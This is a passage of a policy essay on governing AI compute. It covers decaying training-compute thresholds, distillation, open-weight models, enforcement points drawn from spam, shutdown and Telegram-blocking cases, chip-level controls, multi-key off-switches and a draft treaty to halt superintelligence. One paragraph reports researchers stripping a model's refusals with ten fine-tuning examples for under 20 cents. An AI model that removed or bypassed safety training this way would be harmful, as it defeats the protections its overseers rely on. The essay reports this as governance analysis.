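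The same calculation gives the time until a small cluster can train a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, and 1,000 perform about 1.3 × 10^25. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and one treaty proposal would make a cluster of that size the largest allowed without monitoring.

| Annual fall in compute needed | Years until a tenfold fall | Years until 1,000 H100s can do it in a one-year run | Years until 16 H100s can |
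|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| 60-fold | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The run itself would take another year. These figures assume a constant rate of progress and that methods developed on large clusters save as much on small ones, which may not be true. Better chips would shorten the times a little. The owner of 16 chips might need anywhere from eighteen months to more than five years to catch up, and legislators could hardly plan around such a wide range.

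Recent models show that the compute needed for a given level of capability is falling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. It classes both as near the 2025 frontier, although each took a quarter or less of the compute estimated for GPT-4, a 2023 model.

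A fixed threshold also catches a growing number of the largest runs, because frontier developers keep spending more. A regulator who never changes the threshold ends up with many records on the biggest companies and none on a small developer whose model can do what those companies' models could do when the law passed.

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the general case against such rules in her 2024 paper *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Newer small models were already outperforming much larger old ones, and developers could improve a model after training by giving it tools or more time to reason, neither of which adds to its training compute. She also objected that no deployed model had yet reached the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP,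 so the rule rested on a guess about future danger. If governments did use thresholds, she wanted them updated as the field changed and used alongside other measures of risk.

The complaint that the threshold caught nobody no longer holds, since Epoch AI's comparison puts the largest runs of 2025 at around 10^26 FLOP or above. Her argument about small models has held up. It is a strong objection to using compute to measure how dangerous a model is, but a weaker one to using compute to decide which developers must answer questions, because a regulator can then look at the model itself. Someone still has to revise the threshold regularly, and every reduction brings in more developers who pose no danger.

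### Small models that copy large ones

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. Learning from these worked examples takes far less compute than learning everything from raw text. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model along with six smaller ones. It had made the smaller models by training existing open-weight models, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples produced largely with R1.

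This takes little compute. Assuming 5,000 tokens per example, one pass through the examples with a 32-billion-parameter model takes roughly 8 × 10^20 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do that in under two days. It is less than a hundred-thousandth of 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold low enough to cover it would also cover a great deal of ordinary research.

A distilled model is good mainly at what its training examples demonstrate, and it can't exist until someone has trained the large model it copies. If the large model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can look for and close accounts that request answers in bulk. This control has all the weaknesses of customer checks, and it doesn't work for open-weight models, which people can run without an account.

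It has also become easier to adapt an existing model on scattered, low-end chips. The compression methods in *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (Ramasinghe, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2026) sped up this work more than 40-fold over connections of about 200 megabits a second, and the results matched those of training without compression. This may be a harder problem for regulators than the record-breaking pooled runs, because adapting a model takes a small fraction of the compute needed to create it.

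### Open-weight models on modest machines

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can skip training. Barnett puts the largest at around one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 H100s can hold such a model. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up only 15 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming card.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, hosted more than two million by 2025. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed versions on home computers, so no cloud provider has records of their use. The price of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 also fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

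The safeguards in an open-weight model are easy to remove. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid a model's refusals with ten carefully chosen training examples, for less than 20 cents. They did this through OpenAI's service, so the problem also affects closed models, but OpenAI can inspect the examples its customers upload, whereas nobody can inspect what happens on a private machine. European guidelines treat 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and someone who modifies such a model takes on duties only if the change is significant. A change that takes minutes of computing falls far below any such threshold.

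Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models would make matters worse by pushing users towards informal channels and foreign suppliers that Western regulators can't see. His evidence is mostly indirect. He cites chip smuggling and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. The smuggling was a response to hardware controls, and the survey concerned employers' rules, so neither shows what people would do if a government restricted model downloads. He makes a stronger case that restrictions would harm poorer countries, many of which have no chips for training and depend on models that others have released.

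### The window and the price of keeping it open

In a paper published in August 2026, Barnett asks whether governments could still halt or slow AI development if they decided it was necessary. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers favour an international halt. The system he considers would ban training runs above a threshold, move all but small clusters into monitored data centres and restrict research that makes the threshold less effective.

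He lists 15 ways governments could lose this option and rates how easily they could recover from each. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including algorithmic progress and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. He rates distributed training as difficult rather than almost impossible to reverse, because governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. He rates only four as easy to reverse, including subverted monitoring equipment. He doesn't think anyone can identify the point of no return in advance, so he wants governments to act early.

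The argument's strongest point is that a government can relax a control that proves unnecessary, but nobody can make researchers forget a method or recall a file from thousands of computers. His conclusion assumes, though, that future models may be catastrophically dangerous. He also concedes that comprehensive monitoring matters less to governments that accept less assurance, for instance by relying on liability law.

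Barnett's remedies bear directly on state power. As a threshold decays, officials who began with a few hundred data centres have to monitor smaller clusters, and in time they would have to restrict research as well. He suggests regular interviews with individual researchers about their work. He also advises governments to keep the chip supply chain concentrated and to steer small buyers towards renting in the cloud. Both measures would preserve the option to restrain AI, but also the conditions that make customers cheap to monitor and firms easy to coerce.

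### What compute controls can still reach

The newest capabilities still come from the largest clusters. Kryś and colleagues expect the hyperscalers to keep their lead, because they can adopt any method that pooled projects invent and apply it to far more chips. Better algorithms also let a small cluster train a model that matches an older one, while a large cluster moves further ahead. Controls aimed at whoever is training the most advanced models therefore remain much more effective than controls aimed at a fixed capability.

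Mass deployment also needs a lot of hardware. Suppose one H100 can generate 1,000 tokens a second across all its users. A service that generates 10,000 tokens a day for each of 100 million people would then need about 11,600 chips, even if it used a free model. Its operator could hardly avoid dealing with the large owners of compute. But some large-scale uses, such as reading millions of people's messages, need much less compute, so a control on mass deployment would miss one of the uses of AI that people have most reason to fear.

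These controls cannot prevent small-scale misuse. On the same assumption, one fraudster with a single H100 could generate more than 170,000 messages a day, each 500 tokens long. A control strict enough to stop this would have to cover individual chips and, for smaller models, home computers. Once a model is public, governments can only enforce laws against the fraud or hacking itself and make its targets harder to harm. Kryś and colleagues, like others, call for more research on how societies can withstand such misuse.

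A delay can still be useful, for instance if it gives time to repair security flaws before others can exploit them. The owner of 1,000 H100s would need between one and a half and three years to match a new model that took 10^26 FLOP to train, according to the table above. Kryś and colleagues similarly argue that pooled training may need no intervention if it lags well behind the frontier and defences improve in the meantime. But a theft or public release of the model's parameters would end the delay within days, so a government that relies on delay has to care as much about the model's security as about the number of chips.

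### Splitting and shrinking runs under the licensing example

The developer who rents from 32 unlicensed providers would need about twice as much compute as at a single site, by the formula above, because the providers are far apart. A 90-day run would take six months and cost about $780 million instead of $390 million. Few developers have both that much money and a reason to hide. Efficient training is a bigger threat to the proposal. A cluster just below the proposal's limit of 1,000 H100s could train a model with gpt-oss-120B's compute in under five months, and 13 chips could run the largest open-weight models. Neither would need a licence. Lowering the limit to 16 chips would bring the training cluster under the law but not the 13 chips. It would also raise the possible number of licensable clusters outside China and the seven largest owners from 3,350 to more than 200,000, and the government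 would gain the power to cut off the customers of every one of them.

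## Which enforcement points work best

When more efficient training makes a compute threshold less effective, a government can lower the threshold or act at a different enforcement point. It could restrict chip-making equipment, chip sales, the chips themselves, data centres, cloud accounts or the companies that develop models. Governments have applied most of these controls to AI for only a few years, but they have used similar controls on spam, internet access and messaging for much longer, and some of the results are documented.

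### Six criteria

Six criteria help to compare enforcement points:

- Number of actors: how few firms must comply for the control to work.
- Coverage: how much of the activity depends on the point.
- Speed: how soon a decision takes effect.
- Cost of avoidance: how much money and time it takes to do without the point.
- Targeting: whether the state can stop one use and leave others alone.
- Intrusion: how much the control reveals about lawful users or takes away from them.

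The criteria often conflict. If all activity passes through one point, blocking one use there tends to block all the others. Blocking only that use usually requires looking closely at what lawful users are doing.

### Spam and the banks behind it

In 2010 a large trade in medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software depended on spam email. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, looked for the easiest point at which to disrupt this trade. Over three months they collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam, traced who had registered and hosted the sites, and placed more than 100 orders. They obtained bank details for 76 purchases, which led to 13 banks. Three of these banks handled payments for over 95 per cent of the goods, weighted by spam volume.

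Levchenko and colleagues judged banks to be the best target because few wanted the sellers as customers, and a new account for accepting card payments took days or weeks to arrange. Domains and hosting were easier to replace. A single Russian registrar had sold almost 40 per cent of the advertised domains, but there were some 900 accredited registrars, and a new domain could cost less than a dollar. Web hosting was available for $30 a month.

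Companies whose products were being copied soon began complaining to the card networks about sellers' accounts. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues measured the effect in *Priceless* (2012), using 429 successful orders from 40 sales networks over two years. They compared 48 merchant accounts that had drawn complaints with 185 that had not, and checked what happened to the seller after each account fell out of use.

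After a complaint, 69 per cent of sellers moved to a different bank, compared with 45 per cent where nobody had complained. Purchases stopped succeeding at 21 per cent of sellers after complaints and at 18 per cent without them, so complaints mostly drove sellers to new banks instead of out of business. Moving was still expensive, because banks hold back part of a risky merchant's revenue and the seller could lose more than $1 million of it.

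The campaign against pirated software did better. Of the 16 software accounts with complaints, 38 per cent had no further purchases, compared with 18 per cent of those without. For medicines, the figure was lower for accounts with complaints than for those without. McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to the software campaign's persistence in pursuing every seller and each new account the seller opened. The numbers are small and the complainants chose their targets, but messages from people in the trade support this explanation. One software network, OEMPay, told its advertisers in November 2011 that its bank had stopped working and that it would close while it looked for another way to process payments. A participant on a Russian-language forum wrote that all the pirated-software networks had closed.

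Some of the surviving sellers began asking new customers for identity documents to screen out test purchases, and others dropped only the products of the company that had complained. By the end of the study, close to 70 per cent of medicine sales carried a false business category, up from about 10 per cent in 2010. But a workaround helps a seller only if customers accept it. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, studied a service that sold attacks on websites and turned to Bitcoin after losing access to PayPal. Customers who had used regulated payment methods were unlikely to switch.

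The method applies well to AI compute because it considers both the number of suppliers and how quickly and cheaply one can be replaced. Extreme ultraviolet machines resemble the banks because they have only one supplier, which can't be replaced quickly. A single rented chip is more like a domain name, which is easy to replace. The finding about payments does not apply, because a spam seller needs small card payments from thousands of strangers, whereas an AI developer makes a few large payments that almost any bank can transfer. Investigators could also test a spam seller by buying a packet of pills, but renting enough chips for a 10^26 FLOP training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

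### Internet providers and election shutdowns

Freyburg and Garbe (2018) report in *Blocking the Bottleneck* that internet shutdowns accompanied almost a third of national elections in sub-Saharan Africa between 2014 and 2016. Governments cited national security or the danger of false election results. Freyburg and Garbe argue that a government's ability to cut access depends on its relationship with internet providers, particularly on who owns them, because most direct ways of controlling the internet require providers to cooperate.

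The practice continued, and Garbe (2023) reports disruptions at a third of the region's national elections from 2015 to 2020. The frequency of shutdowns doesn't show how much state ownership of telecoms contributes to them. Comparing elections can't easily isolate the effect of ownership either, because a government that keeps telecoms in state hands may also be more willing to silence its opponents.

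For compute, the argument implies that a control shouldn't be judged only by the number of firms that must comply, because fifty state-owned providers may obey more readily than five private ones. Private American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so the US government has to rely on law, contracts or threats, but a government that builds its own national data centres can give orders as the owner. The comparison with internet access is weaker where AI developers can rent chips abroad, since voters can't easily replace their local internet connection.

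### Russia's attempt to block Telegram

Telegram, a messaging service, refused to give Russia's security services its encryption keys. On 13 April 2018 the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, obtained a court order to shut the service down, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia's Internet War and Its Collateral Damage* (2018). Three days later the regulator told internet providers to block Telegram's own network addresses.

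Telegram moved to rented servers. Meduza's *Russia's federal censor blocks millions of IP addresses in crackdown on Telegram* (2018) reports that Roskomnadzor then blocked hundreds of thousands of addresses in Amazon's cloud and later more than a million in Google's. By 18 April, the total number of blocked addresses exceeded 15 million, according to Fortune's *How Telegram Is Trying to Dodge Russia's Service Ban* (2018).

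The Moscow Times' *Telegram Retains Users After Russia's Ban Amid Internet Chaos* (2018) reported that in those first days Telegram showed no sign of losing users, while dozens of other services had problems. Meduza's *The damage done* (2018) listed the disruptions, including to cinema tickets and dental scans. Roskomnadzor denied responsibility, and Meduza could not verify that the blocking had caused each failure.

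Roskomnadzor was trying to stop one cloud customer without going through the cloud provider. Amazon could have closed that customer's account and left the others running. The episode is therefore evidence mainly about governments that can't give the provider orders. Even a cooperative company may be unable to restrict only the intended users. Anthropic, for example, switched off Fable 5 for everyone because it could not identify foreign users.

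Only small AI services could escape the way Telegram did. A messaging service can move to new addresses within hours, and a chatbot that needs a few dozen chips could do much the same. A training run on 32,000 chips could not move this way, because few providers have that many to spare.

### Two taxonomies of compute controls

Two papers from 2026 classify controls designed for compute itself. Both analyse designs and published evidence rather than testing controls in use. They deal with hardware, so they contain little about orders to model developers.

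In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine eight proposals for international AI agreements. They divide enforcement into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding hidden ones, and preventing violations at monitored sites. For each task, they ask how small a facility can be before the control fails.

Searching for hidden chips is the first enforcement method to fail as sites get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 has cooling units like those of a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

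Electricity records also become less useful as sites shrink. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. They conclude that searches can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is trying to hide them. A determined state might conceal a site of 10,000 to 100,000. The 10,000 limit depends mainly on the satellite test, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But because the limit depends on heat, more compute will fit beneath it as chips become more efficient.

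In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 control mechanisms by how close they are to being usable: currently deployable, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. He bases the ratings on his own reading of the literature and takes the more cautious view where sources disagree. He then judges how well each mechanism suits domestic regulation, an agreement between two states, a wider treaty and voluntary action by industry.

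Ansari rates export controls, physical inspections, cloud billing records and account closures as deployable. He rates identity checks and software that locates chips as near-term, and chips that count their own operations or switch themselves off as needing more research. Domestic regulators can therefore rely largely on existing tools, but a treaty would depend most on the least mature ones. Ansari calls the 2023 executive order a functional precedent for identity checks, which is too generous because the Commerce Department never finished the rules needed to implement them.

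The two papers disagree about controls inside chips. Koopmanschap and Barten include them in a set of measures they consider technically sufficient, whereas Ansari stresses that no tested product meets the need. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Koopmanschap and Barten also assume that inspectors have constant access and can cut the power to a building as a last resort. Cutting the power works with any chip but stops every lawful user in the building.

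They also differ on how long chip manufacturing will stay concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten expect no major change in the coming years, while Ansari describes scenarios in which the advantage erodes by about 2032 or 2036. He cites an estimate that built-in controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began in 2026, the controls would be in wide use between about 2032 and 2034, which may be too late. Huawei's rising output supports Ansari's concern about finished chips, but ASML is still the only source of the most advanced lithography machines.

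Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude that controls on chip supply would remain reasonably effective at low thresholds, but they exclude consumer graphics cards, which have already been used to train an 8.6-billion-parameter model over the internet. Ansari gives more weight to distributed training and better algorithms, and his account is more convincing on this point.

### Scoring the enforcement points

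In the table, 3 is strong and 1 is weak for a state that wants effective but narrow control. A high intrusion score means the control has little effect on lawful users. The scores are judgements about what a state could do starting now. Adding them up would be misleading because the importance of each criterion depends on the state's aim.

| Enforcement point | Few actors | Coverage | Speed | Cost of avoidance | Targeting | Low intrusion | Evidence |
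|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | Experience |
| Chip sales | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Experience |
| On-chip controls | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Design analysis |
| Data centres | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Mostly design analysis |
| Cloud accounts | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Experience of closing accounts, mostly design analysis for monitoring |
| Model developers | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | Experience, mainly one order |

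Restricting chip-making equipment leaves gaps in coverage, despite ASML's monopoly. Huawei ships hundreds of thousands of AI chips a year without ASML's most advanced machines, and the restrictions do not affect chips that developers already own.

Controls on chip sales don't affect chips already sold, but a country cut off from new ones still falls behind quickly. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the stock at the end of the year was new. Smuggling and renting compute abroad soften the effect of the controls.

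On-chip controls score low on speed because building permits into chips and replacing the old ones would take years, even though a permit could then stop a chip within weeks. This score applies to operating licences and off-switches. Location checks are closer to use and much less intrusive, but they can't stop a chip from running. Ansari notes that even a state with specialised laboratories could hardly tamper with thousands of chips one at a time. But an attacker who altered the design before manufacture could compromise all of them at once, so on-chip controls don't get a 3 for avoidance.

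Data centres score 1 for targeting because closing one stops everyone using it. Inspectors may be able to distinguish training from other work, but cutting the power stops both. Cloud accounts score higher because a provider can close one customer's account without affecting others, although this still stops everything that customer runs.

Cloud accounts rate in the middle for cost of avoidance because an account is easy to replace for someone who rents one chip but hard for someone who rents 32,000. They get only 2 for coverage because Google and Meta use nearly a quarter of the world's AI compute themselves, without a customer account.

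Model developers score 3 for targeting, despite the suspension of Fable 5, because they can withdraw one model or train a model to refuse one kind of request. They are less precise at excluding users of one nationality. Users can easily avoid controls by switching to a rival or an open-weight model. Developers score low on intrusion because hundreds of millions of lawful users can lose a service at once.

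### Matching the point to the aim

To slow a rival state, a government needs controls that have wide coverage and are hard to avoid. It has little reason to distinguish between uses of compute. Chip-making equipment is the best enforcement point if the government can wait several years, and controls on chip sales help in the meantime. Governments have the most experience with these controls. Evidence from export controls suggests that they can delay a rival, but not that they can permanently keep a large state from obtaining advanced AI.

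Data centres and cloud accounts together work best for overseeing frontier training. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs 32,000 H100s, three times the number below which searches for data centres become unreliable. Cloud records can show who is renting the chips, while inspections cover companies that train on their own chips. The government needs information for this but not necessarily the power to stop anyone, so it can limit its monitoring to a few very large users.

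The case for this pairing comes mostly from design analysis. Ansari points out that the United States, the European Union and Britain have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, and have had no independent technical means of checking them. Adding controls also helps less than it seems to if they miss the same cases. Suppose sales records miss 10 per cent of chips and inspections miss half of the clusters they are meant to find. If the two failures were independent, 5 per cent of chips would escape both. But someone who buys chips secretly will probably also house them in an inconspicuous building, which could bring the share close to 10 per cent.

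A government that wants to stop one customer should start with the cloud account, because providers routinely close accounts and can do so within hours. The customer may reappear elsewhere, as the spam sellers did, so the order has to cover every provider with enough spare chips, and someone has to watch for new accounts under other names. If the customer owns its chips, there is no account to close, and the government would have to go to the data centre, or to the courts if the customer runs the building itself.

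The developer is the best enforcement point for withdrawing a single model, provided that the model runs only on servers the developer controls. None of the hardware controls can withdraw one model without disrupting other work.

### Enforcement points under the licensing example

The licensing example acts mainly through cloud accounts, so it suits a government that wants to stop particular customers. It would do little to slow a rival state, and it could withdraw a model only by cutting off the developer's other work. Searches for unlicensed clusters start to become unreliable at 10,000 H100-equivalents, ten times the licensing threshold. Raising the threshold to 10,000 would give inspectors a reasonable chance of finding unlicensed clusters, and would reduce the possible number of clusters outside China and the seven largest owners from 3,350 to 335. But a cluster just under the new limit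 could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in less than ten months without a licence.

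## Limiting the power that compute controls give a state

Raising the licensing threshold from 1,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents would make evasion easier to detect and subject fewer people to government control. Legislators can further limit the power a compute law gives the state by restricting what officials may learn, whom they may cut off from compute, and how long their powers last. Any of these limits can fail, some without anyone noticing.

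### Thresholds that exempt ordinary users

A high compute threshold stops officials from using a law about frontier AI against students, small firms or local newspapers. Dividing the world's compute by the threshold gives the largest number of customers the law could cover at once. Vendors had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so a threshold of 10,000 could cover at most 2,000 customers, a threshold of 1,000 at most 20,000, and a threshold of 16 at most 1.25 million.

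In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expects the 10^26 FLOP threshold to rise over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems. Oversight could then concentrate on five to ten of the world's largest companies. But a regulator who wants to keep a fixed capability under control has to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. If a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents fell threefold each year while the world's compute tripled, the maximum number of customers it could cover would rise ninefold a year, from 2,000 to 162,000 in two years. Whether oversight stays narrow therefore depends on who can change the threshold. Officials could be allowed to raise it, but lowering it should require a vote in the legislature.

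### Court orders and bans on reuse

If officials need a court order to see a customer's records, they can't search them out of curiosity or spite. Getting each order also takes work, which preserves some of the practical protection behind the tenfold cost test. This safeguard is weak if a judge can approve whole programmes, as the FISA court did under Section 702, or if the judge hears only from the government and the customer never learns of the order. A stronger rule would require each order to name a customer and a suspected offence, and require officials to tell the customer within a fixed time.

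A ban on reuse covers data that officials already hold lawfully. It would stop a tax office or an angry minister from searching a register that the legislature created to find dangerous training runs. The ban has to be in a statute, because a president can add a new purpose to an executive order by signing another order, as happened with the American identity checks.

Even a statutory ban on reusing register data is hard to enforce. An official who sees a company's name in the register can request the same information from the provider under a different law, and the company could hardly prove that the register prompted the request. Deleting a customer's records a year after the rental ends works better because nobody can reuse them after that, but it also makes them unavailable to investigators looking into older incidents.

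### Verification that discloses only compliance

An official enforcing a limit on training needs to know whether a company exceeded it, but not what the company was training. Belfield describes a proposal by Shavit in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. If a company had declared 100,000 chips idle but was secretly using 10,000 of them, testing 44 at random would give a 99 per cent chance of picking at least one busy chip.

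Ansari describes a simpler scheme by Egan and Heim. Cloud providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reached a set fraction of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Providers could start doing this with their billing records, but the scheme would miss customers who split their work among several companies.

A more ambitious design, FlexHEG, would put a second processor next to the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. According to Gomes, it could combine results from many chips to prove that a model took less than a given amount of compute, without disclosing technical details. Its rules could be updated to keep them from becoming obsolete. But whoever controlled the updates could also make the chips check for something else, such as whether a customer was running a model the government disliked.

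Yes-or-no answers can also disclose a great deal if officials may keep asking. If they can pick a new limit after each answer, ten questions would narrow the possible range of a customer's total compute to about a thousandth of its original size. The law should therefore fix the questions in advance.

### Sharing control of an off-switch

Gomes wants slowing or disabling chips to require authorisation from several parties, so that no single government, vendor or regulator controls that power. He draws on a proposal by Sastry and colleagues for chips that carry out an instruction only if several key holders have signed it. The design is modelled on a lock used on nuclear weapons, which requires more than one authorised person to agree.

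Suppose that there are five key holders and an order to disable chips needs three signatures. Someone who wants to misuse the power must capture three of them, by bribery, threats or appointment. Someone who wants to block a justified order must also capture three, because the remaining two can't reach the required number. In general, with n holders and m signatures needed:

holders to capture for misuse = m

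holders to capture to block = n − m + 1

The table adds the probability of each outcome if every holder has an independent 10 per cent chance of capture.

| Signatures needed | Captured holders needed for misuse | Captured holders needed to block | Chance of misuse | Chance of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.05% | 8% |
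| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.001% | 41% |

These probabilities apply only if the holders are independent. If one president can appoint and dismiss three of the five, capturing the president is enough. Holders in different countries are harder to capture together, but a government may refuse to let foreigners veto an urgent order.

If chips need regular permits to run, requiring more signatures makes them easier to shut down, because key holders can stop them by refusing to sign. If renewal takes three signatures out of five, three holders can shut the chips down by refusing. If it takes only two, four would have to refuse, and two corrupt holders could keep smuggled chips running. Shared keys protect only the mechanism inside the chip. A government that can't get enough holders to cooperate can still order the provider to close the account, or cut the power to the building.

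### Public logs and expiry dates

A public log of enforcement acts makes it harder to punish people selectively and in secret. If a licensing office had cut off compute access for three of a minister's critics and nobody else, a journalist could see the pattern in the log. Gomes proposes recording every licence, check and enforcement act in a log that reveals any later alteration. Civil society organisations would have the right to inspect it and to challenge decisions before an independent body.

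Officials may fail to log every cut-off order, as the FBI has failed to track all its searches of Section 702 data. Legislators could address this by giving an order no legal force until it has a log number, and by making a provider that obeys an unlogged order liable to the customer. The provider would then have its own reason to insist on an entry. Officials could still pressure a provider without creating a log entry, for example by hinting over the telephone at trouble with its licence. Publishing the log can also ruin a customer whom a court later clears, so the log might withhold the customer's name until the customer has had a hearing.

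An emergency power with an expiry date can't become permanent just because nobody repeals it. But Section 702 shows two weaknesses of expiry dates. Collection continued under existing orders after the law lapsed, and supporters hoped to renew the law through a defence bill that Congress always passes. An expiry clause should therefore end the orders as well as the law. It can also require a separate vote on renewal, though a later legislature could drop that requirement.

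### The case for monitoring every cluster above 16 chips

A 2025 draft international agreement by Scher and colleagues would give governments much more power over compute than these safeguards allow. It aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do so safely. Scher and colleagues believe such a system could cause human extinction, and that even a 10 per cent chance of this justifies a halt that might last decades.

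The United States and China would lead the agreement. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in the 2023 executive order. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Within 120 days, every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

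Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s because so few individuals own that many, and because a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach the banned level even if it ran efficiently. They want the chips in known places because they don't trust current technology to monitor them remotely, and because consolidated clusters are easier to disable. They admit that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult.

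Scher and colleagues also accept that a government could abuse centralised infrastructure and the monitoring of researchers, but they argue that the present course is more dangerous. In their view, a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and between one and ten people might then control it. A halt would give societies time to develop institutions that could prevent this. That danger exists only if the company can control the system, which they doubt anyone can do soon, so their case rests mainly on the risk of extinction. Someone who thinks extinction unlikely would be accepting extensive monitoring now to avoid a concentration of power that may never happen.

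The draft contains several safeguards:

- The United States and China form the initial executive council, and each can veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement.
- Emergency changes to the thresholds lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them.
- Inspections of suspected sites need the council's consent and can't exceed 20 a year in any country.
- Whistleblowers get legal protection and can seek asylum, and contracts can't silence them.
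- A state that sabotages or attacks another's AI facilities must publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and the council reviews the action.

Most of these limits protect governments from one another. An American company gains little from China's veto if both governments want to shut it down, and only states can raise a dispute under the agreement. The technical body must pass everything it receives to both Washington and Beijing, including declarations about companies in other countries. The two council members can amend the agreement without the consent of the other parties, and it has no expiry date. The permitted monitoring methods include chips that the council can disable remotely. Before withdrawing, a country must give up its larger clusters or make them permanently inoperable.

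The whistleblower clause is the draft's best protection for individuals, and a domestic law could adopt it without the rest. The 30-day limit is also useful, though the article that sets it doesn't specify whether the technical body could issue the same change again.

### Open models and protection by statute

Gomes warns that restrictions drive users out of sight unless they have a supervised alternative. This applies to small clusters as well as to open-weight models. A university that would file a short form about its 20 chips may split or hide them if it would otherwise have to move them into a monitored facility.

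Gomes favours controls built into chips, which narrows his disagreement with Scher and colleagues. Under his proposal, the chips would log large training runs, stop unauthorised copying of the most capable models and check in with an authority at intervals. A chip that missed a check-in would lose some capability but wouldn't shut down at once. His own sources give good reasons for caution. Vipra expects governments to extend such controls to computing they find inconvenient, and Heim warns that a remote off-switch could deter even allied countries from using the chips. Gomes relies on shared authorisation, logs and expiry dates to prevent this, but nobody has tested that combination on AI compute.

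The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, holds that laws rather than company policies should protect people from surveillance. Experience with cloud and AI companies supports this view. Microsoft reviewed Unit 8200's use of its cloud only after a newspaper report, and the Pentagon had a deal with OpenAI within hours of its break with Anthropic. So even if most companies refuse on principle, that may not protect anyone. A law that forbids the state to conduct the surveillance applies no matter which company the state asks, and even if the state buys its own chips.

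Statutes are an imperfect safeguard because governments can remove protections as well as create them. In 2024, for example, Congress widened the range of companies subject to Section 702. Company policy is still useful as a second obstacle, particularly while the law is out of date, but a company can change it quickly under a new chief executive or when threatened with the loss of a contract.

### National compute and a wider spread of owners

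A country can reduce its exposure to a foreign government by building its own data centres, often called sovereign compute. Foreign customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of an American directive, but a company running an open-weight model in a domestic data centre would have kept its service. Gomes sees open-weight models as one of the most practical ways to build national AI capacity in poorer countries, which can adapt them on conventional servers without owning training chips. Renting a foreign company's model may be cheap, but it gives a country less independence because the data still passes through that company.

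The independence is incomplete because most of the chips will still be Nvidia's, so the United States can refuse to supply more, and because an American operator remains subject to American law. Under the draft agreement, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members, but non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries.

National compute also gives the home government more power, because a government can give orders to a domestic provider more easily than to a foreign one. If it owns the data centre, it may not need a formal order at all. An opposition newspaper that rents servers abroad would be more exposed to government pressure if the law made it use domestic ones. National compute is therefore a better safeguard when its use is voluntary.

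Gomes suggests that regional authorities, under bodies such as the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) or Mercosur, settle disputes and check that chips comply with the rules. His main aim is to prevent rich countries from controlling verification. Such an authority might also protect a company from its own government, but only if that government couldn't overrule the authority.

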